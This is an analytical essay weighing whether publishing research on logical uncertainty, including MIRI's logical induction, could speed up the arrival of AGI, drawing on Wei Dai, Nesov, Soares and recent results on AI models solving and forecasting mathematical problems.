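A published theory of logical uncertainty would be closest to an idea hazard, since it would give builders a general approach and leave the engineering to them. Bostrom also classifies hazards by their effects, and under that scheme it would be a development hazard, in which progress in some field leads to capabilities that then do harm. This can happen without an enemy. For example, the physicists who worked out quantum mechanics before the war contributed to nuclear weapons without intending to.

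Bostrom lists the foundations of probability theory among the fields that AI pioneers may draw on, along with neuroscience, computer science and semiconductor physics, so his list gives little reason to single out logical uncertainty. He adds that carrying a risk doesn't make a development bad on balance, or mean that people shouldn't pursue it vigorously.

Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, a 2020 summary of Bostrom's paper, suggests the term "potential information hazard" when information might carry a risk worth bearing in mind but nobody has a specific reason to expect harm from it. Calling all of biological research an information hazard, for example, would be unhelpful. The weaker term seems right for logical uncertainty, because the commenters' account of how harm could come about starts from a guess about what AGI requires.

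Warning people about a topic can itself be hazardous. In the discussion of Slepnev's unfinished paper, one participant pointed out that Wei Dai was well known outside LessWrong, so it might be dangerous for him to confirm in public that logical uncertainty was dangerous. The same participant couldn't see what the danger might be in "knowing that I don't know everything I know". Bostrom argues more generally that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may take the secrecy as a sign that the idea is valuable.

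Wei Dai originally asked about differential progress, which means advancing safety-relevant knowledge faster than knowledge that mainly makes systems more capable. The order matters most if the final stages of AI development go quickly. Muehlhauser and Salamon describe an "intelligence explosion", in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than people. Developers who built human-level AI without knowing how to make it safe might then have little time to learn.

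Suppose that AGI is 20 years away and that the knowledge needed to make it safe is 30 years away. A discovery that brings both two years closer leaves the gap at ten years. If a second discovery instead brings AGI two years closer and the safety knowledge five years closer, the gap narrows to seven years. By the standard of differential progress, the second discovery is an improvement, even though it makes AGI arrive sooner.

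### Who would gain from a theory

Whether careless builders would gain as much as careful ones depends on what the research produces. It might produce a standard that defines good reasoning about unproved claims. Soares and Fallenstein wanted such a standard for judging whether an agent's reasoning can be trusted, but a builder who only cares that a system performs well has little use for one. A fast method of reasoning, however, would make any system more capable, whoever built it.

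Christiano expected theory to favour the careful side. In the 2013 discussion of the paper on probabilities that describe themselves, he wrote that AI progress in general was probably harmful to society, good for people now alive but modestly bad for the average person in the far future. He thought work "with a theoretical bias" was more likely to be helpful and not very bad on net, but he gave no detailed argument for the difference. When pressed, he said it was plausible that theoretical work by people concerned about safety also did net harm to society, if one left out its effect on their reputation.

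Wei Dai gave an example of how theory could help a careless builder. Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, predicts the future by Solomonoff induction and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Wei Dai wrote that there was reason to think AIXI would fail because its decision theory was wrong, and that the people trying to make it practical didn't seem to have realised this. If so, a researcher who published the correction might make a failing design work. The example concerns decision theory, but publishing a correction to how a system handles unproved claims could have the same effect.

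Dangerous topics are also hard to separate from safe ones. Vladimir Nesov, the inventor of counterfactual mugging, objected in the 2012 workshop discussion that decision theory can't be separated from the theory of Friendly AI. Thinking about decisions had helped clarify what it means for an agent to have beliefs and preferences, and builders would need to understand both to give an AI the right goals. He wrote that "we lose automatically" if everyone stops developing that theory.

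Later results partly support him. The 2012 comment classed logical uncertainty as dangerous and reflection as safer. But the self-trust theorem came out of logical induction, so researchers who had avoided logical uncertainty would have missed their best result on reflection.

Even if the research sped up AGI and safety equally, Wei Dai could still object. He preferred to wait for whole brain emulation or some way of making people more intelligent, and then return to Friendly AI with those advantages. Suppose that in the example above emulation is 19 years away, so that it arrives a year before AGI. The discovery that brings both AGI and safety two years closer leaves the gap between them unchanged, but AGI now arrives in 18 years, before emulation. Bostrom describes something similar in weapons research. If a country's secrets leak whenever it gets more than a generation ahead, rushing to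 invent the next weapon may not extend its lead, and may only bring both sides sooner to a level where wars are more destructive.

The premise that careless builders gain at least as much as careful ones is plausible for fast methods but doubtful for definitions and impossibility proofs, which make up much of the published research. Wei Dai's version of the argument requires only that careless builders gain something, provided that the alternatives he was waiting for are as good as he thought.

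### Whether publication changes the date

Publishing a result can speed up AGI only if the people building it would otherwise have had the result later or not at all. Nesov argued that if a few people decide not to think about decision theory, and so don't discuss it in public, this hardly reduces the number of people who could contribute to unfriendly AI. Wei Dai replied that the people in the discussion seemed to be a large portion of those trying to get decision theory right for AI, so their choices might matter more than Nesov supposed.

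MIRI was less dominant in logical uncertainty. Gaifman, Savage, Hacking, Garber and Hutter's group had all published on it by 2012, and anyone who thought they had to solve the problem to build AGI could have started from that work. But MIRI introduced logical induction in 2016, and it isn't obvious who else would have found it soon.

For publication to be hazardous, the result also has to reach builders who will use it. In his reply to Slepnev's comment, Wei Dai predicted that if somebody published UDT, academics would probably either ignore it or take it up without the concern about AI risk. He imagined them remarking that the Institute once had the "(incredibly obvious)" idea that decisions are logical facts, and then trying the trick to see whether it made their AI do something interesting. Publication would do no harm if they ignored it. The second outcome fits the argument well, but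 Wei Dai said he had no particularly good intuitions about how academia works and deferred to anyone who thought the Institute could gain a lot from publishing.

He was least sure about the social consequences. The Institute might keep "ownership" of the ideas and use them to interest people in AI risk, which would be good. Or the ideas might attract people who just wanted interesting technical results, and more researchers would then work on the subject.

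In a much later comment, Wei Dai wrote that making a discovery even decades early may have small or unpredictable long-term consequences. This seems to weaken the case for holding results back. But he added that in some fields, including AI safety, advancing the science by a few months or years could have a large effect, presumably a good one. If so, a few months could presumably matter for a dangerous capability as well.

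Researchers could in principle keep the benefits and avoid the risk by working in private. Nesov considered this, but thought the community was still too weak to close itself off and its ideas too feeble to pose much risk, so secrecy should probably come later. Wei Dai answered that secrecy would also reduce the work's benefits, and that secrets are very hard to keep. Muehlhauser's case for writing papers suggests another drawback of secrecy, since other people can find the errors in an argument only once someone has stated it clearly.

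This step is therefore weaker than the step about who gains. Slepnev's abandoned draft is the only paper that commenters connect with the worry. He had other reasons for abandoning it and said in the same comment that he would try again.

### Lost time against gained safety

Wei Dai thought that if publishing did bring AGI forward, the gain in safety would be too small to make up for it. He argued that even a complete solution to decision theory would leave so many other problems that the chance of building a Friendly AI would still be tiny, unless brain emulation or intelligence amplification came first. In his view, working on decision theory was therefore counterproductive if it raised the probability of unfriendly AI arriving before those technologies "by even a small delta". He thought the work could resume once they had arrived or were close, or if it became clear that building AI from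 scratch was much easier.

He also doubted that researchers would know when they had finished. In another comment, he wrote that Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction had both looked really good at some point but turned out to be incomplete or not quite right. If a Friendly AI team came up with similar ideas, he couldn't see how it would gain enough confidence that they were final.

How much a small delta matters depends on what people would be giving up. Say that emulation and AGI are equally likely to come first, and that the chance of a good outcome is 40% if emulation does and 5% if AGI does. The overall chance is

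0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%.

If publishing makes AGI one percentage point more likely to come first, the theory has to raise the chance of a good outcome after AGI from 5% to about 5.7% just to break even. If the chance of a good outcome after emulation is only 6%, the theory has to raise the 5% only to about 5.02%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the two sides disagree. Small changes in which technology is likely to come first matter to someone who expects emulation to help a great deal, but they matter little to someone who expects the future to go badly either way.

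Nesov was close to the second position. He accepted that brain emulation could give researchers thousands of subjective years to work on the problem, compared with perhaps 50 to 80 years before it. But AGI researchers would get the extra time too, and in any given period AGI seemed much more likely to be finished than Friendly AI. Wei Dai thought the race would be fairer after emulation. Because Friendly AI is much harder than AGI, its developers would need a large advantage in resources to win before emulation, but a small advantage might be enough afterwards. He also thought a group that dominated emulation would have no strong reason to hurry into AGI. Nesov replied, "No strong reason but natural stupidity", and took this as grounds to develop enough theory beforehand to make a deliberate delay respectable.

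His main objection was that abstaining has a risk of its own. A period without catastrophe can still end in one, whereas a working Friendly AI would be stable. If disaster were otherwise inevitable, bringing it forward wouldn't make it more likely, and even a slim chance of avoiding it would be worth some lost time. Nesov later recalled putting the probability of never solving Friendly AI at something like 95% if people researched it before emulation, and 97% if they didn't. On those figures, research raises the chance of success from 3% to 5%. This is a large relative gain, but a difference of two percentage points between rough guesses is too small to settle much. Nesov also admitted in the original exchange that he didn't understand the matter clearly enough.

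One commenter called this kind of trade a mistake, arguing that long-term effects are too unpredictable to justify a fairly predictable short-term loss. The commenter, who admitted to writing from a strong emotional reaction, said researchers should halt all work until they had reached agreement with Wei Dai and anyone else who had reservations. But unpredictability also counts against abstaining, since whether a delay helps depends on what people do with it over decades.

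Christiano replied that publishing could also improve the reputation of people concerned about safety. He argued that as long as they did only a very small share of all good AI work, the direct effects of their research, good or bad, were small compared with the effect on their reputation. Good mathematics would show that the field had concrete questions and would make its warnings more credible. Another participant added that crisp technical problems might attract able people who would later turn to questions of strategy. Christiano called the case for publishing relatively clear when reputation was included, but noted that this was "potentially self-serving reasoning".

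The reputational benefit depends on outsiders connecting the mathematics with the concern about risk. Wei Dai forecast that academics who adopted UDT would drop that connection, in which case the benefit would vanish and the downside would remain. Bostrom mentions another drawback of seeking respectability. Able researchers in a field that attracts cranks may protect their reputations by using more formalism than the subject needs, which makes their work less effective. The small share makes the direct effects small only if logical uncertainty is one useful topic among many. If building AGI required a solution to it, a tiny group that found one could have a very large effect.

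Nate Soares, who led MIRI by then, gave the fullest answer to Wei Dai in an online question-and-answer session in 2015. Wei Dai had asked how he could tell whether MIRI's strategy did good overall, given that its ideas might prove irrelevant or might eventually help others build unfriendly AI. Soares granted much of the argument, writing that a good formal understanding of reasoning under logical uncertainty was "quite likely to shorten AI timelines". But he could see only two ways for things to go well. Either people build an aligned AGI from scratch, or the world coordinates well enough to proceed slowly or to reach brain emulation without anyone building a dangerous AI on the way. Both looked hard to him, but he thought the first was slightly more promising.

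He expected the default path to lead almost entirely to unfriendly AI, so he concluded that MIRI's research would mostly hasten losses that would have happened anyway, while turning a few into wins. He preferred ten years until AGI, with practical systems built on a decade of formal understanding, to twenty years with systems built from "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches".

Soares's conclusion follows if the default outcome is as bad as he believed. Someone who thought that things had an even chance of going well by default would consider ten lost years a much greater loss, because more time could have improved some of the outcomes brought forward. His comparison also leaves out a possibility that matters to Wei Dai, in which AGI is still twenty years away and careful researchers spend those years working on the theory without publishing it. Soares would have to show that they couldn't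 make as much progress that way, or that the people who eventually built AGI wouldn't use their findings.

Another reason to publish applies if safety work builds on the risky result. A commenter on Convergence Analysis' post describes a technology A that does both good and harm, and a technology B that removes the harm but depends on A. Holding back A looks wise before it exists, but once it does, further delay also holds back B. Logical uncertainty fits this pattern if Friendly AI requires it, an assumption made in the 2012 comment. In that case, someone has to develop the theory eventually, and Wei Dai's advice to wait makes sense only if they would be in a better position to do it later.

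## Whether capable AI needs a theory of logical uncertainty

The argument against publishing starts from a guess that people who build AGI need a theory of logical uncertainty, or would gain a great deal from one. The guess can seem stronger than it is, because it resembles something that hardly anyone disputes. Three claims need separating:

- A capable system must cope with logical uncertainty.
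- The people who build such a system need an explicit theory of logical uncertainty.
- A theory would make systems much more capable, even if their builders could manage without one.

Brewing shows how one claim like these can be true while another is false. Beer needs yeast to ferment, but people brewed it for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast did. They didn't need microbiology, though brewing became far more reliable once Louis Pasteur and others had developed it.

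No machine can work out every consequence of the information it has, so any capable system has to handle logical uncertainty somehow. That alone doesn't make publication hazardous, because the hazard also depends on the other two claims.

### What MIRI claimed

In 2016, Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI and had twelve anonymous reviewers assess three of MIRI's recent papers. Two of the papers had each solved a different half of the problem of logical uncertainty. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied that he expected any AGI to face problems it could solve only by handling uncertainty under "heavy deductive limitations".

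He also described the whole problem of AI as one of logical uncertainty. Let f be a function that takes an AI's next action and returns a number for how good the universe will be if the AI takes it. The AI needs an action that makes f large. Even with a complete definition of f, it couldn't calculate f for every action, so it would have to guess at values that the definition already fixes. Soares treats uncertainty about the physical world similarly, as uncertainty about what the laws of physics entail and about where in the universe one is.

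This is a good case that AGI must cope with logical uncertainty, but it leaves open whether builders need a theory of it. Soares seems to have thought they could do without one. He wrote that practical advanced systems will "almost certainly not be logic-based" and that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. One reviewer thought developers were unlikely to gain a strongly principled understanding of how their systems reason, and Soares agreed that this was the default. He guessed that he and the reviewer disagreed about how hard it would be to make such systems safe. So he wanted the theory partly because he expected people to build smarter-than-human AI without it.

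In one reply, Soares comes closer to saying that builders need a theory of logical uncertainty. A reviewer had objected that real agents will rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb, instead of proving theorems. Soares answered that if the heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, they probably won't work well either. If he is right, builders with a mistaken ideal could get stuck. But a method produced by training doesn't have to approximate any ideal its builders hold, and it might approximate a good one that nobody has written down.

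There is also some historical support. The essay *Agent foundations* points out that people invented programming languages able to express any computation before they built computers able to run them. They also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before building quantum computers. But people brewed beer long before they understood fermentation, so these examples show only that theory sometimes has to come first.

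MIRI's case is stronger for the claim that a theory would add capability. Soares expected that methods for handling logical uncertainty would help people design systems that reason abstractly, much as ordinary probability theory helps them design AI now. He had said in 2015 that a good formal understanding would probably bring AGI sooner.

One reviewer gave an example of how understanding a system's errors better can improve it. Q-learning, a popular method for training systems by reward, estimates how much each action is worth and favours the action with the highest estimate. If ten actions are all worth nothing and the estimates contain random errors, the highest estimate will almost always be above zero, so the system overestimates what it can gain. A variant called double Q-learning corrects this, and modern systems performed better with it. But the researchers who found the correction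 were studying one algorithm and didn't need a general theory of unproved claims. Soares agreed that this kind of work was worthwhile but thought the machine learning community was well placed to do it without MIRI. If so, such improvements will come whether or not MIRI publishes anything.

### Doubts that the theory applies

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published an assessment of the part of MIRI's research that includes logical uncertainty. He asked whether this research would help make AI safe, but several of his reasons also bear on whether it would help make AI capable.

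Dewey gave the research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if it became highly developed and little other work on alignment took place. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other approaches, such as training systems to reason in ways that people approve of. He had found no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone design the system or fix its faults. He also understood from other researchers that the leading systems of the day would be extremely difficult to relate to such descriptions. In theory, a neural network that predicts its inputs might count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but knowing this might not help anyone understand how the network works or fails. An approximation that kept the theory's guarantees might also need too much computation to be practical.

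Much of Dewey's remaining confidence came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look like the machine learning of 2017. The leading systems of 2026 are still trained neural networks, so that possibility now deserves less weight.

A theory that doesn't apply to the systems people build is neither very useful nor very dangerous. But Dewey's percentages don't carry over directly, because a theory must describe a system accurately to give confidence that the system is safe. Someone who only wants better performance can take a loose idea from the theory and see whether it helps. Dewey himself reports that two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, and he thought it plausible that logical uncertainty could play a similar role.

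Soares replied in the discussion that he expected a broad understanding of how a system reasons to help developers keep it directed at the goals they intended. He said MIRI was working on logical uncertainty for that reason, not because it foresaw a specific failure in systems whose developers didn't understand the subject.

According to the post *My take on agent foundations*, people often mistakenly think that researchers in the field want to build an AGI out of parts such as a decision theory module and a logical induction module. This is a personal view that the author hadn't discussed with MIRI, but it fits what Soares wrote. On this view, the valuable part of logical induction is the criterion, and the algorithm matters mainly because it shows that the criterion can be satisfied. An aligned AGI's reasoning would meet the criterion, but the AGI would probably look little like the algorithm.

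If that is right, a careless builder who reads the paper gets a standard for judging beliefs but no component to install. This makes the research safer to publish, though less so than it first appears. Machine learning trains systems to score well on a chosen measure, so a builder can try to develop a method by using the standard as that measure.

### What became of logical induction

Some researchers have started to explore this route. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes "bounded Dutch books" as a training objective for language models and cites *Logical Induction*. Dutch books are much older than logical induction, so the citation doesn't show that the proposal depended on that paper.

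The people known to have built on logical induction are mostly theorists, some of whom worked at MIRI. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport start from it in their work on trust between agents, and Demski and Martín Soto had earlier used it in a version of updateless decision theory (UDT). MIRI itself has moved on from this research and, according to *We are confused about agency*, now concentrates on education and communication.

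No deployed AI system is known to use logical induction. The published algorithm is far too slow, so a deployed system could only use some idea adapted from it, and companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to rule this out. But if the paper had contained something AI developers badly needed, there would probably be clearer signs after ten years. The lack of such signs is weaker evidence about what an efficient successor would do, since nobody has found one.

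### Solving open problems without the theory

Research mathematics tests how well a system copes with logical uncertainty. Before they have a proof, mathematicians working on a conjecture have to judge which intermediate claims are probably true and which approaches are worth more time.

Trained models have quickly improved at mathematical reasoning. In July 2025, an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students. It worked under exam conditions, without tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), OpenAI's researchers credited general-purpose reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more computing time for each answer. They said they had done very little work specific to the competition. Google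 also trained its competition model by reinforcement learning, using data on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. In a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google said it also gave the model solutions to earlier problems and some general hints.

Early in 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions had not been published. The publicly available models they tested confidently produced proofs of all ten, but only two passed expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. In a later batch of ten, at least seven problems received a passing answer from at least one of four systems. By August, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten came with complete proofs in Lean, a programming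 language in which a computer can check every step.

OpenAI says its models had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks, so it turned to open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a new test in the FrontierMath series, consists of 68 conjectures with no known proof as of August 2026. A model gets credit only for proving a conjecture or its negation.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model had produced them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's strongest public service. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

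Much of this remains unverified. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He says people should treat the claim about single prompts as unverified until they can run the model themselves.

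Outsiders also can't work out how often the model succeeds. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant. OpenAI hasn't published the problems on which the model failed. The model's success rate may therefore differ from the roughly 9% you get by dividing 372 by 4,000.

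OpenAI has said little about how it built this model. Companies have said they built the earlier models using reinforcement learning, a lot of computing time and suitable training data. Their accounts don't mention a theory of logical uncertainty.

This counts heavily against the claim that builders need an explicit theory. It would do so even if many of the October manuscripts turned out to be wrong, because the ten results from August have complete Lean proofs. Someone who still holds the claim could argue that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can often check whether a proof is right, so a model can learn from huge numbers of attempts. An AI that has to decide once whether to hand control to a successor gets no such practice. This is a fair point about reliability, but the 2012 guess was about whether people could build AGI at all, and one would expect the lack of a theory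 to show up first in mathematics.

### How well models judge their own chances

A system can solve hard problems and still have poor judgement about which ones it can solve. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had made a similar point about *Inductive Coherence*, arguing that a system that misses a pattern can still be safe if its probabilities are well calibrated. An inductively coherent system, by contrast, may be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as more computing would correct the mistake.

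Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, measured this kind of judgement in a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked the model to list 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, all in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies curved spaces. On 12 August, the model gave each one a probability of success. By 1 September it had tried them all, with access to the web, computing tools and parallel copies of itself. The researchers removed 13 entries that had already been solved or whose statements were faulty or unclear. The results for the other 87 were as follows.

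| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The model's stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved nine. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The model scored 0.351. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and a constant 10% would have scored about 0.09, though choosing 10% requires hindsight. The model's probabilities were still informative, because there is about a 71% chance that it gave a randomly chosen solved problem a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one.

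Some of the overconfidence probably comes from the design. The model chose its own problems and kept those with high estimates, which favours estimates that are too high, as in Q-learning. The sample is also smaller than it looks, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. Some of the Lean proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library can't yet express, so Lean doesn't check the whole argument.

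Much of the model's uncertainty about whether it will solve a problem is logical, because its success depends largely on the outcome of a long computation that it hasn't run. But the experiment doesn't measure how well the model judges whether a conjecture is true. That is a separate question, because a mathematician can be almost certain that Goldbach's conjecture is true and equally certain of never proving it.

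Judging a finished argument should be easier. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to OpenAI models. A model could return a proof, a counterexample or "unresolved". Unresolved conjectures went to a stronger model, for up to three rounds. The models claimed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. A fresh copy of the same model then reviewed each claim and rejected 16% of the arguments that another copy had presented as complete.

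No expert checked these results, and two copies of a model may miss the same errors, so the true error rate could be higher than the reviews suggest. Some counterexamples also relied on mistakes in the wording of the conjectures. One such counterexample was the trivial group, the group with only one element, which the mathematicians who posed the conjecture had probably meant to exclude.

One model can also reject another's proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most prominent results in the October release, and the response described the result as "a serious hallucination". Either the unreleased model's proof was wrong or GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged a good one.

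People are not reliable judges here either. Khaitan and colleagues remark that mathematicians often spend years on problems with no end in sight. Jenne and colleagues sampled conjectures from human mathematicians, who presumably thought them more likely true than false, yet the models produced more claimed counterexamples than claimed proofs.

Models therefore have a lot of room to improve, so a theory could still make them much more capable. The hazard argument now depends mainly on the claim that it would. But a builder could correct much of the overconfidence without a theory, by keeping a record of past forecasts. If only about 5% of the problems that the model rates between 50% and 59% turn out to be solvable, the builder can read "55%" as "5%". With only nine successes, these corrections would be rough, but more attempts would improve them.

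With this correction, the builder would know how much success to expect, but it would hardly change which problems look most promising. Ranking the problems better would save more effort. The 17 problems that the model rated at 75% or above included four of the nine it solved. If every problem takes equal work, attempting only those 17 would have produced almost half the solutions with about a fifth of the effort. A model that could pick out all nine in advance would need only about a tenth of the effort.

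Logical induction's guarantees hold only in the long run, so they don't ensure that it can rank particular lines of proof by how promising they are before any are attempted. An efficient theory that made this possible would be far more useful to AI developers. Nobody has one, and ordinary training may bring the same improvement first.

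## How MIRI decided what to publish

MIRI repeatedly had to decide whether to release new results about logical uncertainty before anyone knew where they would lead. In 2013 it debated one release and planned to debate another. It published logical induction in 2016 after checking whether the result was dangerous, and in November 2018 it began keeping most of its research private.

Wei Dai suspected that a whole line of research might do more harm than good, whereas MIRI carried on with the research and checked particular results before releasing them. Checking a result didn't mean that MIRI thought it was dangerous.

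### Two results in 2013

The first result was by Christiano, Yudkowsky and others, on probabilities that describe themselves, and came out of a MIRI workshop in November 2012. MIRI debated whether to publish it and decided to go ahead. MIRI's *Greetings from the Executive Director* (2013), written during that year's July workshop, lists the paper among six that MIRI had released so far that year.

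The second result came up in a LessWrong thread, *Recent MIRI workshop results?*, after someone asked how the July workshop had gone. Qiaochu, who had attended, replied that Yudkowsky wanted participants to be more cautious about making workshop results public. Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wasn't sure "more cautious" was right. He said one result from July was "something we should debate publishing", as MIRI had done with the earlier result on probabilistic logic.

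One reader asked whether the doubt was about the result's correctness or its safety. Another asked whether MIRI thought the ideas were too close to being useful for making an AGI, and worried that if so, it was overestimating its work. One participant answered, "No." Muehlhauser said that he had been a few doors down from the workshop and didn't yet know anything about the result. But he wrote that the concern in MIRI's past safety meetings had not been that a result might be "maybe 3% of the AGI puzzle". He called the strategic issues "more subtle than that" but didn't explain what they were.

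His mention of safety meetings shows that MIRI had considered whether results could do harm. But little in the exchange suggests that MIRI saw this result as a step towards AGI. Muehlhauser added that his median estimate for the arrival of AGI was about 2065, and that MIRI's recent work hadn't changed it.

### Reasons for waiting

One participant, apparently Qiaochu, had at first shared the worry that MIRI was overrating its work, but defended the delay because waiting when unsure did little harm. MIRI could release a paper in August that it had held back in July, but it couldn't take back a paper that people had already read.

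This is a good argument for a short delay if MIRI expected to learn something in the meantime, but a poor one for a long delay, because the same reasoning would apply again every month. The reader who had asked about AGI found the argument reasonable and suggested setting a specific waiting period.

Another participant replied that a modest result can still do harm, because whether an effect is good or bad doesn't depend on its size. If each of a hundred results lowered the chance of a good outcome by a hundredth of a percentage point, together they would lower it by a full point. Someone who ignores small harms should also ignore small benefits, and would then never do anything small. This is a fair answer to the charge of self-importance, but it doesn't favour secrecy in particular, because the benefits of publishing small results also add up, as does the time researchers spend discussing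 whether to publish them.

The reader who had asked about AGI was more concerned about MIRI's motives. Academics usually hold back a result because it isn't notable enough, they hope to improve it, or they have something better to publish. If MIRI was holding back results because of their relevance to AGI, it was probably overestimating the results, which would reflect badly on its judgement. MIRI also needed substantial publications to get mainstream academics to take its concerns about AI seriously.

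Someone else was happy for MIRI to stop and think whenever a result worried anyone, even if this was a little embarrassing. The critic conceded that the habit could be useful, because if MIRI found something important a few years later, outsiders would be less likely to notice that it had suddenly gone quiet.

Talking about secrecy also had a downside. One commenter complained that people who read only part of the thread would think MIRI was badly calibrated. Another concluded that you shouldn't mention having something you may not want to make public.

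### What publishing brought

Muehlhauser didn't name the July result, so it is hard to tell what became of it. MIRI took until December 2014 to release one result from that workshop, Sawin and Demski's report on becoming certain of universal claims. That delay isn't good evidence of a safety concern, because write-ups had often taken quite a while to appear, even as drafts, according to *Results from MIRI's December workshop*. In December 2013, five months after the July discussion, MIRI tried to publish faster by having workshop participants write up results on the spot. Several of the resulting reports build on work from the July and November workshops, according to MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

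MIRI had already seen some benefits from publishing. One commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the earlier result, was pleased that the mathematicians John Baez and Timothy Gowers seemed interested. The commenter had become considerably more confident that MIRI could produce solid, original mathematics, and thought such results would attract more mathematicians.

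Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records an October 2013 discussion of these benefits. Holden Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should concentrate on building its own Friendly AI, perhaps with a partner, or on producing "public goods" that anyone could use. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of going to a random AGI project that was about to destroy the world and making its AI safe by showing it some results. He said the project would need to have been very concerned about safety from the start. Muehlhauser said that technical research interested academics much more than strategic research did, and attracted very able people. Christiano had just given a talk at Harvard on the latest version of the probabilistic logic work.

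If Yudkowsky was right, publishing would do little to make careless builders careful. Most of the benefit would have to come from finding colleagues and giving MIRI's warnings more weight. The benefit of finding colleagues was also uncertain, as Jacob Steinhardt, who also took part, wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the work.

### Checking logical induction

The clearest evidence that MIRI reviewed a result for safety is a statement by Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member and president of the Center for Applied Rationality, quoted in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares 2018). She said that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it, although it contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. She said MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, a predecessor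 of UDT, which she considered an even more extreme example.

Salamon was listing things about MIRI that would look mostly "inane" to someone who didn't understand its aims, not warning anyone about logical induction. She didn't say who carried out the review, what they would have counted as dangerous or how long they took.

MIRI then published the criterion, the algorithm and the proofs in full. Soares thought the gain in safety was worth AGI arriving earlier, so he couldn't reject a paper just because it might help people build AGI. He could reject it only if it would do more harm than the research programme as a whole was already expected to do.

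A reviewer could easily have seen that the algorithm was too slow to use, but would have found it much harder to foresee what others might build from the idea. AI developers have made no visible use of the work since then, which supports MIRI's decision to publish. It doesn't show that the review was good, because publishing without a review would have had the same result.

### Private by default

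Two years later MIRI reversed its normal practice. Under what Soares called a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, most results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. The announcement has his byline, but several staff members helped write it.

The reasons Soares gave could all hold even if MIRI had found nothing dangerous. Several were about speed, since MIRI was in a hurry and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time. He compared such ideas to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electromagnetism filled hundreds of pages before James Clerk Maxwell expressed them in a few equations. He thought most AI researchers could wait until MIRI understood its ideas better, just as most scientists could wait for Maxwell's equations. He cited logical induction as something the average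 machine learning researcher had little use for.

The safety reason concerned what Soares called deconfusion, becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He described two ways that successful deconfusion work might turn out, each with an analogy.

In the first case, MIRI's insights about logical uncertainty would resemble interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with upper and lower bounds. If a number lies between 15 and 17, its square root lies between 3.87 and 4.13. The method guarantees that an error is no larger than the user assumed, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. In that case, MIRI should spread its insights as widely as possible.

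In the second case, the work would resemble probability theory. Probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, even though nobody can sort pictures of cats with probability theory alone, and a programmer can build a system that sorts them without thinking much about the theory. If MIRI's insights were like this, publishing them might lead to much more capable AI, perhaps many years later. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which ideas a given insight would lead to, so he favoured caution and possibly very long delays.

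Logical induction could fit either analogy. It extends probability theory to unproved claims, which suggests the second. But so far people have cited it mainly for its account of good reasoning, which looks more like the first.

The safety reason is also weaker if AGI is close. Soares acknowledged that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence how people built it, and their effect would depend mostly on whether they applied directly to deep learning systems. MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon AGI would come, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if it came soon. The progress of neural networks since 2018 has made early AGI, the case in which he worried less about publishing, look more likely.

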